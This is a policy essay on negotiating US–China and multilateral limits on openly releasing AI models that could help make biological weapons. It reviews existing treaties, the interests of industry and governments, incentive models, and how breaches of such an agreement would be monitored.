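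They would also keep chip controls and Chinese access to American models off the agenda. The talks could cover ways to make open models safer, but in their view the United States should not use the talks to press China to restrict open models. China would see that as an attempt to hold back its AI industry, and the American government itself encourages open release. Limits on releases might come later, once the two sides trust each other more.

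This is a good plan for sharing tests but a weak one for withholding models. Keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons makes sense for each country whatever the other does. But in the earlier example of holdouts, withholding an American open model gained four months only once China had joined. If Washington considered only measures worth taking alone, it would have little reason to withhold the model, and those four months would be lost.

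The best reply is that an exchange could change what each government wants. Chinese restraint gained three months even without the United States, and a pathogen would threaten people in China too. If Chinese officials saw convincing evidence that a model could help an amateur make one, they might stop its release for their own reasons. But this could take years of meetings, and MacCarthy and Schonander do not explain what should happen if a model crosses the threshold before the governments trust each other. In a later article on the American review, MacCarthy supports covering open-weight models and cooperating with China, which is hard to do if the two governments do not discuss restrictions.

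Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, wants more than an exchange, including agreements that would probably place "some constraints on China's development of AI" and "modest constraints on U ...". This approach is attractive because it would change what developers do, whereas a government can attend technical meetings and still let a company publish whatever it likes.

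MacCarthy and Schonander reply that this treats the talks as arms control, for which the two countries don't trust each other enough. McGuire also wants tighter chip controls to preserve the largest possible American lead. He says these need not rule out cooperation on safety, but his advice makes this distrust worse, because Chinese negotiators could reasonably suspect that safety limits were another way to slow them down. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that chips were still in dispute when the leaders met, and the Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions three days earlier.

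Limits on development would also go further than needed to prevent terrorism, because a developer can train a dangerous model and sell guarded access to it without giving terrorists a copy. A rule that covered only the publication of weights would let the United States and China keep competing over capability, which should make it easier to accept than McGuire's proposal. It would still burden China more, because Chinese companies rely more on open release.

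The industry analyst Paul Triolo takes a position between the two. He does not expect arms control but thinks the governments could define red lines on biosecurity and use by nonstate actors, among other subjects. MacCarthy and Schonander consider even this too ambitious for the next phase. A ban on openly releasing models above a threshold of biological capability would be one such red line, and it is narrow enough that governments could negotiate it without settling the rest of Triolo's list.

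### Is an agreement on AI and biological weapons realistic?

Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, doubts that governments will reach any agreement of this kind. Lewis argues that an agreement needs a shared sense of danger, a common view that governments must act on it, and few participants. American and Soviet leaders' memories of the Second World War and the Cuban Missile Crisis made nuclear agreements possible. He sees nothing comparable for AI. China worries about AI weapons but seems to think it can manage the risk without pausing development.

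Lewis also warns that China might negotiate in order to slow the United States down. He writes that in talks on conventional arms, China was careful to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. Negotiators should consider this risk when they choose what to measure, because a limit on training computation, for example, could cover American models and miss more efficient Chinese ones.

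China held its first session with the United States in September, a month after Lewis wrote that China and Russia appeared unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the Americans. This weakens Lewis's argument, though it shows only that China is willing to talk. The history of biological weapons also gives some reason to doubt that governments need a crisis before they will agree. The United States renounced biological weapons unilaterally in 1969, without having suffered a major biological attack, and by 1972 governments had agreed on a treaty banning them. Lewis could fairly answer that the Soviet Union joined that treaty and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme.

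Lewis also argues that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, since they may infect the attacker, and that AI doesn't change this. The risk of infection should deter a state, but it has less effect on someone willing to die. Lewis recalls only two uses of such weapons, in a salad bar and a subway car. He leaves out the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001, which the FBI blamed on a government biodefence scientist. One concern is that AI could give some of that kind of expertise to people who now lack it.

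The difficulty of verification is a better objection. Legitimate laboratories and factories use the same equipment as a weapons programme, and Lewis notes that earlier negotiators even considered restrictions on breweries. In 1998 the United States mistakenly bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan because satellite images and soil samples seemed to show weapons work. An agreement limited to open release largely avoids this difficulty, because a developer cannot offer weights to everyone in secret.

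### Security Council Resolution 1540

Lewis would ask what needs to be added to existing agreements. Resolution 1540 has the most suitable purpose. The Security Council adopted it in 2004 to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors, and it binds every UN member state. Governments must not support non-state actors who seek these weapons. They must make it a crime for non-state actors to make or acquire them, and must control "related materials" through measures such as secure storage, border checks and export licences.

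The resolution does not mention AI, and publishing a general-purpose model is very different from knowingly helping a terrorist. But its definition of related materials includes technology that could be used to design or produce these weapons, if a multilateral arrangement or national control list covers it. Model weights could therefore qualify if governments put models above a certain threshold on their control lists. It is less clear whether a listing by China alone would oblige Brazil, for example, to control the same model. A new resolution could settle this by naming such models.

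A Security Council resolution would be faster than a treaty. President George W. Bush proposed what became Resolution 1540 in September 2003, and the Council adopted it seven months later. But any of the five permanent members could veto a similar resolution on AI, and Russia might do so for unrelated reasons. In 2004, many states disliked having 15 governments write laws for everyone. Countries without frontier developers would have even more reason to object if the Council's members included the main producers of AI.

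More than 180 states have reported their measures to the Council's committee, and many have passed new laws. The committee relies mainly on these reports and cannot inspect laboratories or fine governments that do nothing. Controls on biological materials have tended to lag behind those on nuclear ones. Nobody can say how many attacks the resolution has prevented. Its record suggests that the Council can get rules into national law around the world, but would be poor at judging whether a particular model is dangerous.

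### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans its members from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological agents and toxins that have no peaceful justification. The ban also covers weapons and equipment designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes. Members may not pass any of these items to anyone or help other states make them. Each government must also prevent such activities on its own territory.

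Model weights fit the convention badly because they are neither a biological agent nor equipment designed for hostile use, and the same model could help develop a vaccine. The duty to prevent weapons development at home is more promising, since a government could cite it as a reason to stop a release. At their next review conference, due by 2027, members could also adopt a common understanding that this duty covers AI models above an agreed level of biological ability. They have affirmed at past conferences that the ban applies to new science.

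In another article, however, members promise to allow the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific information for peaceful purposes. A country without frontier developers could argue that withholding a powerful biology model breaks this promise, and it would have a reasonable case unless its researchers could use the model under supervision.

The Biological Weapons Convention has helped to make biological weapons disreputable, and no government openly claims to have them. It has done much less to detect cheating. It has no inspectors and only a handful of support staff, compared with about 500 staff at the organization that enforces the chemical weapons ban. Years of talks on verification collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, and in December 2024 a working group failed to agree on a new package because it needed consensus. Trump told the UN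 in 2025 that the United States would lead work on an AI system to verify compliance with the convention, so his administration has some interest in it. But a forum in which one member can block any decision should not decide on model releases that may be weeks away.

### The Australia Group

The Australia Group shows how governments can apply the same controls without a treaty. It began in 1985, after Iraq had used imported chemicals to make weapons for its war with Iran. Its participants agree on lists of chemicals, pathogens, equipment and related technology, and each requires an export licence for these items under its own law. The arrangement isn't legally binding, but if one participant refuses an export, the others undertake to consult it before they approve a similar sale. This makes it harder for the buyer to get the item from another participant.

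The lists already include some software. In 2021 the group added certain programs for machines that assemble DNA, so it could in principle add model weights too. But its controls on technology exempt information in the public domain, as American export law generally does, so the group would have to state that a developer needs a licence before first publishing a listed model.

The group has probably made it harder for states to buy what they need for a weapons programme, although China and Russia do not belong to it and China has export controls of its own. It has been less effective against terrorists inside member countries. Aum Shinrikyo made the nerve agent sarin in Japan, a founding participant, and export controls did not stop it because it bought the chemicals inside the country through front companies. Similarly, a rule that treated open release only as an export might not cover an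 American who downloads an American model, so each country would need to restrict publication itself.

The group's promise that members will not undercut one another would be worth copying. If a panel in China refused to approve a model's release, for instance, the United States would consult China before letting the same developer publish it through an American subsidiary. But the two countries would have to make this promise outside the group, since China is unlikely to join a group it did not help design.

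### Other international bodies

The UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel has 40 experts who summarize the evidence without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together once a year. Its first meeting is scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. Neither body can stop a release, and their mandate excludes military uses. They would help a release agreement mainly by giving states without frontier developers a place to see the evidence and comment on the threshold. American support is doubtful, since the United States voted against the panel's membership in February 2026.

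The network of AI safety institutes has more practical knowledge. Governments launched it in November 2024, and its members have run joint tests to learn why laboratories get different results from the same model. A release agreement needs this kind of work, because a Chinese and an American laboratory will otherwise argue about each other's methods. MacCarthy and Schonander regret that the network left China out. In 2025, Chinese institutions formed China's AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the safety institutes. The network's members could invite it to a single joint exercise without admitting it to the network's other work.

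Researchers have gone further than governments on this. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out of an April 2025 meeting of scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere, including people from leading AI companies. It sorts research into assessing risk, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after deployment, and identifies work that rivals could share without giving away a commercial advantage, such as ways to measure danger. It is a research agenda, so nobody who supports it has promised to withhold a model. But it is good evidence that Chinese and American scientists can agree on what to measure, so it would be a sensible starting point for the technical part of an agreement.

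In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which might have its headquarters in Shanghai. It would appeal to countries that want access to AI and feel excluded from Western-led groups. But the United States is unlikely to accept a body that China leads, and many of the countries the organization is meant to attract would probably resist a strict rule on open models.

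The G7 has the opposite weakness, because it excludes China. In 2023 its members published a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI, and since 2025 companies have been able to report on their compliance through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. MacCarthy and Schonander also mention an idea, raised at a G7 meeting in 2026, for an American-led coalition to shape AI rules. The G7 could help align American, European and Japanese policy, but that would gain little time if Chinese developers kept openly releasing capable models.

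### Where companies have a formal role

Companies are full members of the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about threats, worrying capabilities and weaknesses in their models. The forum could spread a warning quickly, but Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai are not members.

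The most relevant company promise is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds. Publishing weights is a form of deployment, so the promise should cover open release. The signatories included Meta, Mistral, Amazon and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), but not Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

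Companies have no formal role under Resolution 1540, the Biological Weapons Convention or the Australia Group, or in the US–China dialogue as publicly described. Lewis would keep it that way because he thinks private participants turn negotiations into seminars, but Triolo wants experts from AI laboratories at the talks. Governments could address both concerns by negotiating the rule themselves while company engineers help write the tests.

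### A treaty, an industry code or parallel commitments?

A treaty would last longest and give governments the clearest duty to control their developers, but it would be slow. After years of negotiation, the Biological Weapons Convention took almost three years from opening for signature to come into force, and the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve a treaty. By the time it took effect, the models, and perhaps the right tests, would have changed several times. A treaty could leave the technical details to an expert committee, but governments would first have to trust that committee with decisions about their most valuable companies.

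An industry code could start within weeks, but one company outside it can defeat it. A signatory can also ignore it, as Meta seems to have ignored its own safety policy in 2025. Competition authorities may object when rival companies agree to keep products off the market. A code would work better as a way to rehearse the testing while governments write the rules.

Parallel national commitments are the best way to begin, provided that each depends on the other. The United States and China would announce the same capability threshold and minimum testing period. Each would stop its own developers from publishing any model that failed testing, for as long as the other did the same. Unlike in the parallel exchange that MacCarthy and Schonander recommend, the restrictions would be reciprocal. China could use the export licences it proposed in October. The American government would have to widen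 its review and probably get clearer legal power from Congress, which could delay the start.

Governments have made arms commitments quickly by acting without a treaty. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from ships and foreign bases. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps for the Soviet Union eight days later. The arrangement removed thousands of weapons from service, but it included no inspections, so other governments could never be sure how fully Russia had carried out its part. Either side could also have reversed it at will.

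A release agreement in this form would be just as easy to abandon but harder to break unnoticed, because publication is visible. It would need a written text, since the September statements show that two governments can appear to agree while committing to very little. It would also need a rule for developers in other countries. If the first two governments could make the arrangement work for a year, they would have a much stronger case for asking the Security Council to extend it. The other states could then insist on seats on the panel and access to withheld models in return for their support.

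## Bringing reluctant governments and companies to agree

Most of the governments and companies that would have to accept a release agreement currently gain from open release. Some would lose money under any restriction. Others object mainly to broad bans and might accept a rule that covered a few models and bound their rivals equally. Both groups are often right about the benefits of openness, so negotiators need to know what would be lost under a restriction.

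### What people gain from open models

Outsiders can check an open-weight model in ways that a closed one doesn't allow. They can look for flaws the developer missed, repeat the developer's experiments and attack the model with the same tools criminals would use, as Tse and colleagues point out. Some research on how models work internally requires the weights. A university that depends on a company's programming interface can study only what the company lets it see.

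Hospitals, banks, courts and tax offices can keep confidential records in the building by running an open model on their own computers. People can also use open models without a reliable internet connection, and adapt them to languages or professions too small to interest a large company. Businesses save money too. Fortune (2026) reported that American companies such as the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase were switching to Chinese models to cut costs. Even customers who stay with a closed supplier benefit, because the supplier risks losing them.

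Open models also help people defend themselves, as Hugging Face found when commercial American models refused to help it investigate an attack. But Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, doubts that broad access generally helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. Openness may favor defenders in cybersecurity and attackers in biology, because a company can often fix a software flaw within days, but nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine that fast. The defensive case for openness is therefore weakest for models that could help someone make a biological weapon, which are the ones an agreement most needs to cover.

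Dispersing power is the benefit of open release that is hardest to replace. In June, the Commerce Department in effect took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 away from every user with one letter, which no government could do with an open model. But for the same reason, nobody can recall an open model that is dangerous.

### China

Chinese developers publish weights partly because they lack the computers to serve everyone who wants their models, and publishing lets other companies run the models on their own computers. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report that America's four biggest technology firms put $350 billion or more into AI in 2025, while their Chinese equivalents put in less than $40 billion. An analyst whom Krywko interviewed adds that wide adoption gives a company like Moonshot influence it couldn't get by serving users itself.

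Releasing models openly also helps Chinese companies reach users who don't trust them. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said that in the American market "people just don't accept your API" if you are a Chinese company, meaning they won't send requests to your servers. Wide use then leads to improvements, which attract more users. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US government commission, Luong (2026) counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. Takshashila's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) lists further motives that Americans will like less, including undermining the revenue of closed American developers and drawing users towards Chinese cloud services.

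The Chinese government has its own reasons to support open weights, which let Chinese chipmakers tune their products to leading models and let ministries, banks and the army run those models offline on secret data. Developers could preserve both benefits by giving the weights privately to Chinese chipmakers and ministries. Under a release agreement, China would mainly lose the foreign customers and prestige that open release brings.

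Chinese commentators suspect that safety rules would serve American interests. Chen Xia, a columnist quoted by Asia Times, thinks that Washington wants rules that would keep other countries at a permanent disadvantage, and that it won't compromise on technology access or export controls. American statements give this view some support. In July Amodei called for mandatory safety tests along with tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, two measures he supports partly to keep China from overtaking the United States, so a Chinese official could reasonably suspect that the tests had the same purpose.

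Beijing might still restrict releases for its own reasons. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, expects officials to step in when a security risk outweighs the benefits and they can't reduce it in other ways. A laboratory demonstration that a model can help make a pathogen might persuade them. So might a disaster that foreigners blamed on a Chinese model, as many blamed China for COVID-19. But officials might require safer training and still allow open release. They may also expect American companies to encounter any new danger first, because Chinese models are months behind. That delay would give Chinese officials warning only if the American companies recognized the danger and told them before Chinese models caught up.

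Some Chinese experts already want rules similar to those in a release agreement. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed in May that developers register basic open models, get a security assessment for frontier ones, and in principle not publish models that bear on national security. Huang Li, another scholar, would ban publication of any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons. By early July the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on the most advanced models, and in October it proposed its export controls. American negotiators would probably do better offering to match such a Chinese rule than proposing their own.

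The companies also have different interests. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, kept the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 closed but resumed publishing its top models with Qwen 3.8. A limit would probably cost these two companies less than it would cost Moonshot.

### The US government and the July campaign

The US government wants American open models to compete with Chinese ones, and it dislikes binding rules. Yet after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, reports suggested the administration might ban American companies from using Chinese open models. A White House official called this "baseless speculation". But Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable and using banned chips, and Scott Bessent spoke of sanctions, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*.

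Nearly 200 start-ups in the newly formed Little Tech Association wrote to Trump and other officials to oppose a ban. Suhail Doshi, a member and the founder of Particle, predicted that hundreds of companies would "instantly die". Harry Godfrey, the association's director, asked for targeted safeguards that would not cut off access or raise costs.

In Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the signatories argued that open models widen access to AI, increase competition and let many teams find and fix weaknesses. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared the letter on X on 24 July, and by 3 August more than 270 organizations had signed it, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reads the letter as an attempt to head off a ban or limits on safety grounds. Nvidia had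 also launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members want regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

MacCarthy gives the campaign part of the credit for the government exempting open-weight models from its review, which companies heard about on 4 August. The timing makes that plausible, though the administration had been promoting open models for a year and might have exempted them anyway.

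Many of the campaigners had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and open models could bring it new customers as the big closed developers begin to design their own chips. Replit, which builds its service on other companies' models, wants cheap ones. Forlini (2026) describes these motives in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* and suggests that OpenAI may fear officials deciding which models companies can offer.

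The campaigners were still right to oppose the ban. Stopping American companies from using Chinese models would raise their costs without taking any copies away from terrorists. The letter leaves some room for a different rule, one that keeps developers from publishing a dangerous model. The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", and they accept testing and protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". A rule that required deaths as proof of harm would come too late, but many signatories could support a mass-casualty threshold if a laboratory test can demonstrate the harm.

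Nvidia still has influence. In November, Trump and Vice President JD Vance personally intervened in the Nvidia board's decision to reinstate Huang, who had resigned. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Trump Saw Nvidia's Huang As Protector of Open-Weight AI Models, Report* (2026), they were convinced that only Huang protected American open-weight models. AsiaOne's *Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront in Washington* (2026) describes him as one of the most vocal advocates in Washington of American development of such models.

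The current American administration is very unlikely to accept a general limit on open release. It might accept one that applied only after tests found an unacceptable danger, as most of the American measures proposed in *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* would. Despite its dislike of regulation, it acted drastically against Fable 5 once officials saw a threat to national security. Reciprocal limits in China would also reassure officials that American developers were not leaving the market to Chinese ones.

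### Developers of closed models

Limits on open release would help companies that sell closed models, because free competitors hold down their prices. Anthropic and OpenAI had a particular reason to care in July, when both were preparing to go public. Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese open-model company 01.AI, wrote that the names missing from the July letter were far more interesting than those on it, according to The Next Web.

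The Next Web also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had pushed hardest for curbs on Chinese models, which looks too simple because OpenAI signed the letter and Anthropic denies ever advocating a ban on open-weight models. Amodei calls harmless open models a public good and says banning American businesses from using them would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping attackers. But he supports chip controls and action against distillation, which would also weaken Anthropic's Chinese rivals. The law firm Mishcon de Reya objects that keeping capability out of the wrong state's hands may be correct American policy but is "not a safety argument".

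Developers of closed models can profit from warnings about open ones. Their warnings may still be right, but others should judge them. Independent testers can find out whether a model helps novices make a pathogen without relying on Anthropic's opinion. Closed developers should have no vote on a competitor's release, and they should have to put their own models through the same tests. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has asked for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. If Anthropic agreed to a test that could delay its own products, that would be better evidence of sincerity than a statement about other companies' models.

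Closed developers could also gain from clear rules. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told journalists that the company had to work "very closely with the government" before it released a GPT-5.6 model in June. A published test with a deadline might suit OpenAI better than unpredictable government requests.

### Countries that can't build their own models

Many governments want open models for reasons besides price. The supplier of a closed model can change the terms or withdraw the model, and a ministry may not want to send tax or medical records abroad, as Policy Circle's *China’s AI strategy is built for the world beyond America* explains. The American order against Fable 5 in June gave these governments good reason to worry, because foreign customers had no say in it.

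China offers reluctant governments an alternative. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries, including Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Russia, founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed the year before. The next day Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that open-source AI was a "rare historic opportunity", according to bne IntelliNews' *Xi positions China to challenge US grip on global AI rules* (2026). Singapore's national AI programme has built a model on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

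Downloading weights makes these countries less dependent on foreign companies, but they still need chips, and a Chinese company decides whether to publish the next version. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese professor whom Cheung and Wang quote, expects that countries that adopt Chinese models will also accept Chinese technical standards.

The worst agreement for these countries would let the United States and China keep the best models for themselves. China would find that awkward to defend, because China promotes a narrative of "inclusive AI" (Zheng, 2026, *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*). Other countries could use this to demand access to the withheld models in return for their support.

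### Would release rules entrench a few companies?

Critics fear that restrictions would leave advanced AI in the hands of a few companies. In *Cutting-off Access to Chinese Open-Weight AI Models*, published in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, Tang (2026) argues that limits on Chinese models would strengthen large American AI companies and give them less reason to lower prices. A Chinese newspaper is not a neutral source on this, but Tang is probably right that a ban would have these effects.

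The best reply is that a release agreement needs to cover only the most capable models, as Tse and colleagues' framework does. Start-ups that build on other companies' models could keep using those already published and any new ones below the threshold. The developers still covered should also be able to afford the testing. If a full test cost $3 million, it would add 1 per cent to the cost of a $300 million model but double the cost of a $3 million model, which is why small models need an exemption.

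This reply will weaken over time. A mass-casualty threshold stays fixed while models improve, so an ability that only the best models have in 2027 may be common by 2030. If nearly every capable model then has enough biological knowledge to cross the threshold, open models will stop improving while closed ones continue, which would produce the concentration of power the critics fear.

Developers could avoid this by filtering hazardous biology out of the training data, so that an open model could keep improving at programming, translation or law. Better defences against disease would also let the panel raise the threshold. An agreement should therefore fund both. Its members should also have to renew it every two or three years, so that it lapses if it has become too restrictive to justify.

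Even a narrow rule would create some models that companies could sell but not openly release, which would give closed developers an advantage. A developer whose model failed the test could reduce that advantage by licensing it to several competing inference providers that agreed to guard and monitor it. If five providers each had an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5 per cent. For 200 approved downloads at the same risk, it would be 87 per cent. Even 5 per cent is high for a model that could help start a pandemic, so the panel might be able to allow only one or two providers.

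Governments could also abuse the rule. A panel dominated by the United States and China might block a model's release for political reasons and call it a safety decision. This would be harder if the panel had to publish its reasons and other states held some of its seats.

### When each developer expects the other to publish

Even developers that want to keep a dangerous model private may end up publishing it. Suppose A and B have equally capable models above the threshold. If only one publishes, it gains 2 points of business and the other loses 2. If both publish, neither gains or loses business. Once either model is public, both developers also lose from possible attacks, and for simplicity this loss is the same whether one or both publish.

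The table shows each developer's total when both expect to lose 1 point from attacks, and when both expect to lose 4. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Outcome | Small fear of attack (cost of 1) | Serious fear of attack (cost of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | A: 0, B: 0 | A: 0, B: 0 |
| Only A publishes | A: +1, B: −3 | A: −2, B: −6 |
| Only B publishes | A: −3, B: +1 | A: −6, B: −2 |
| Both publish | A: −1, B: −1 | A: −4, B: −4 |

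If A and B are only slightly afraid, each does better by publishing, no matter what the other does. When B holds back, A gets 1 by publishing and 0 by holding back. When B publishes, A loses 1 by publishing and 3 by holding back. In this prisoner's dilemma, both publish and lose 1, although both would have been better off holding back.

If both seriously fear the same attack, A prefers to hold back as long as B does, because A would lose 2 by publishing alone. But if A expects B to publish, the capability will become public anyway, and A loses less by publishing too. Two careful developers can therefore both publish a model that neither wanted to make public. With these numbers, A should hold back only if it thinks B is less than 50 per cent likely to publish.

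Each additional developer makes restraint harder. If developer A has eight rivals and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all eight hold back is only 43 per cent. A would then do better to publish, even though every rival is fairly reliable. Joliot's team faced a similar problem in 1939, when it doubted that every other laboratory would keep its results secret.

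Suppose B promises reciprocity, holding back if A does and publishing immediately if A publishes. A can then no longer win business by publishing alone. Either both hold back or both publish, so A should hold back even if its fear is small. This works only if A believes the promise and B can respond before A captures the market.

Governments have more reason than companies to withhold capable models. A company suffers only a small part of the harm from a pandemic, so it may count that harm as 1 when its government would count it as 400. But governments first have to believe in the danger. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the most advanced Chinese models changes little, because most people lack the computers to run them at a scale that would threaten China's security. That may be true of large cyberattacks, but someone who wants help with a pathogen needs only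 one copy of a model, and it can run slowly. If American and Chinese laboratories tested together whether one slow copy could provide that help, their governments would be more likely to fear the same attack.

### What could persuade them

The easiest way to reduce developers' losses is to ask them to delay a release rather than cancel it. A developer that waits six weeks for a test loses much less than one that can never publish, and it can sell access to the model while it waits. It still loses something by waiting. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 only 73 days apart, so six weeks is more than half the time that GLM-5.2 spent as its latest open model. If every open-weight developer waits equally long, their main loss is falling further behind closed models. The panel should have to vote on any extension and give reasons, so that a delay can't quietly become a ban.

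Guaranteed access for vetted users would matter most to researchers and poorer countries, but existing arrangements depend too much on the developer. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which lets selected organizations use its models to fix security flaws, had grown to 150 organizations in 15 countries by July. MacCarthy and Schonander report that it included no Chinese institutions and that Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. Anthropic may have had good security reasons, but countries are unlikely to give up open models in return for access that an American company can refuse. An agreement should state who qualifies and let rejected applicants appeal. The United States and China will probably not give each other's institutions access to their best models soon, but both could promise it to other countries.

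Defensive tools should be easier to share. Hedlin compares sharing safer methods for open-weight models with China to the United States sharing nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union and later Russia. Governments could also share software fixes and ways to screen DNA orders. These would help a country resist attacks without making it much better at building AI. They would be worth sharing even if the negotiations failed, so sharing them is a good way to build trust, but threatening to withhold them would give a government little leverage.

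Governments can also use their spending to win agreement. Hedlin wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose American open-weight models meet set standards for performance and safety. He also wants some agencies to prefer secure open models when they buy AI. If the money depended on passing the agreement's test, Nvidia and the start-ups would get more American open models and the government would get safer ones. American proposals would also look less like an attempt to hold China back. But the money could increase the number of developers able to publish a dangerous model, so developers should have to accept the release rules before they receive it.

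MacCarthy would instead make compliance with American safety rules a condition of access to the US market. This could put pressure on Moonshot and Alibaba. Webster reports that both seek a share of the revenue from outside inference providers, and American companies host Chinese models. But companies that download the weights and run them privately may pay the developer nothing. The condition would also have to apply to American models, or China would have good reason to call it protectionism.

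Liability is a weak deterrent against releasing models that terrorists could use. Making developers pay for attacks carried out with their models would discourage careless releases, but investigators may find little evidence that an attacker used a downloaded model, and a court may have no power over a foreign developer. No company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. If a company worth $20 billion gave up everything, it would provide about $670 for each of 30 million deaths. Legislators could make better use of liability by rewarding developers whose models pass the independent test with protection from some claims.

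Governments and companies will also want to know that their rivals are joining. An agreement can solve this by taking effect only once the key parties have accepted it, but then any one of them can block it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 listed states and has never taken effect, partly because the United States and China haven't ratified it.

The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer had a more flexible rule. It could take effect once at least 11 states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption had joined, and it did so in January 1989, less than 16 months after the first governments signed. A release agreement could similarly start once it covered most of the leading open and closed models. The United States and China would both have to join, but a single smaller producer couldn't delay it. The Montreal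 Protocol also gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. But chemical companies could sell substitutes for the products they gave up, whereas a company like Moonshot would need another way to compete if it could no longer publish its best model.

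## Monitoring an agreement and responding when a dangerous model is already public

Anyone can see an open release, so the main rule of a release agreement would be unusually easy to monitor. Members would also promise to test their models properly, report what they find and keep withheld weights secure. These promises would be much harder to monitor because outsiders can see almost none of that work.

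### How each breach would show

| Breach | How it would show | Who would probably notice | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing without approval | The files appear online | Anyone, within hours | A match with the copy that testers hold |
| Publishing a different model from the one tested | The two sets of files differ | Testers or a repository | A comparison of the files |
| Weak testing | Other laboratories find more dangerous ability | Rival developers, AISI or CAISI | A repeat test with full access |
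| Hiding bad results | Often it wouldn't | Employees | Internal records and testimony |
| Theft of weights | Odd network traffic, or a copy for sale | The developer's security staff or an intelligence agency | Access logs and a match with the stolen copy |
| A deliberate leak | It would look like theft | The same people | Logs, messages or a confession, and perhaps nothing |

Testers can easily check whether a published model is the one they approved. They compute a hash, a short code derived from a file's contents, and anyone who downloads the model can compute it again. Changing a single weight changes the hash. If the panel publishes the hash with its approval, a developer can't submit a weak version and then publish a stronger one unnoticed. Compressed versions have different hashes, so developers would have to register each one.

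A hash can't identify a copy that somebody has altered. Tse and colleagues describe methods that can, such as tracing a copy to its base model or putting a watermark in the weights, but people can defeat both with some effort. Tracing works best when the person responsible is careless and the developer cooperates. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model on Hugging Face, and people noticed that its answers were much like those of Mistral's models. Within days Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an older model.

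A developer that discovers a danger in its own laboratory could hide the result and hope that independent testers miss it. Independent tests reduce the harm from hidden results, but the hiding itself is harder to detect. Members should therefore require developers to hand over their internal results, and treat a false statement as seriously as an unapproved release. They should also protect employees who report false statements, as California's SB 53 does. This protection may help less in a country where it is dangerous to report a company the government favors.

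For models too weak to need the full test, the panel could repeat a random sample of the developers' own tests. If it repeats one in five, a developer that cheats on one model has a 20 per cent chance of having that test repeated, while a developer that cheats on five has a 67 per cent chance of having at least one repeated (1 − 0.8^5). A repeat catches the cheating only if the second test is good enough.

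It may be impossible to tell a deliberate leak from a theft. A developer that wanted to evade the rules could leave a server poorly guarded and blame hackers. The simplest solution is to hold developers responsible for losing withheld weights whatever their intention, and to reduce the penalty sharply if they report the loss within a day. Without that reduction, the rule would encourage them to conceal real thefts.

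An employee who privately gives the weights to a terrorist group leaves nothing for the public to find. Only the developer's security team or an intelligence agency is likely to discover the leak.

### What repositories, cloud companies and inference providers can do

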